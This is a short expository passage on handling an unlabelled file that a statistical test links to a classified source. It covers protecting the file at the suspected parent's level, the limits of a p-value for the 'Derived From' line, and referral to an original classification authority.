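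If a test flags an unlabelled file on the agency's own systems, the engineer should protect the file at the suspected parent's classification level while looking for a record of its origin. A p-value can't go on the "Derived From" line, which has to name a source or a guide. Even proof of descent identifies only the likely source, and the engineer still has to decide whether the file reveals what made that source classified. If no record turns up, the engineer should send the file to an original classification authority with all the test results, including negative ones.
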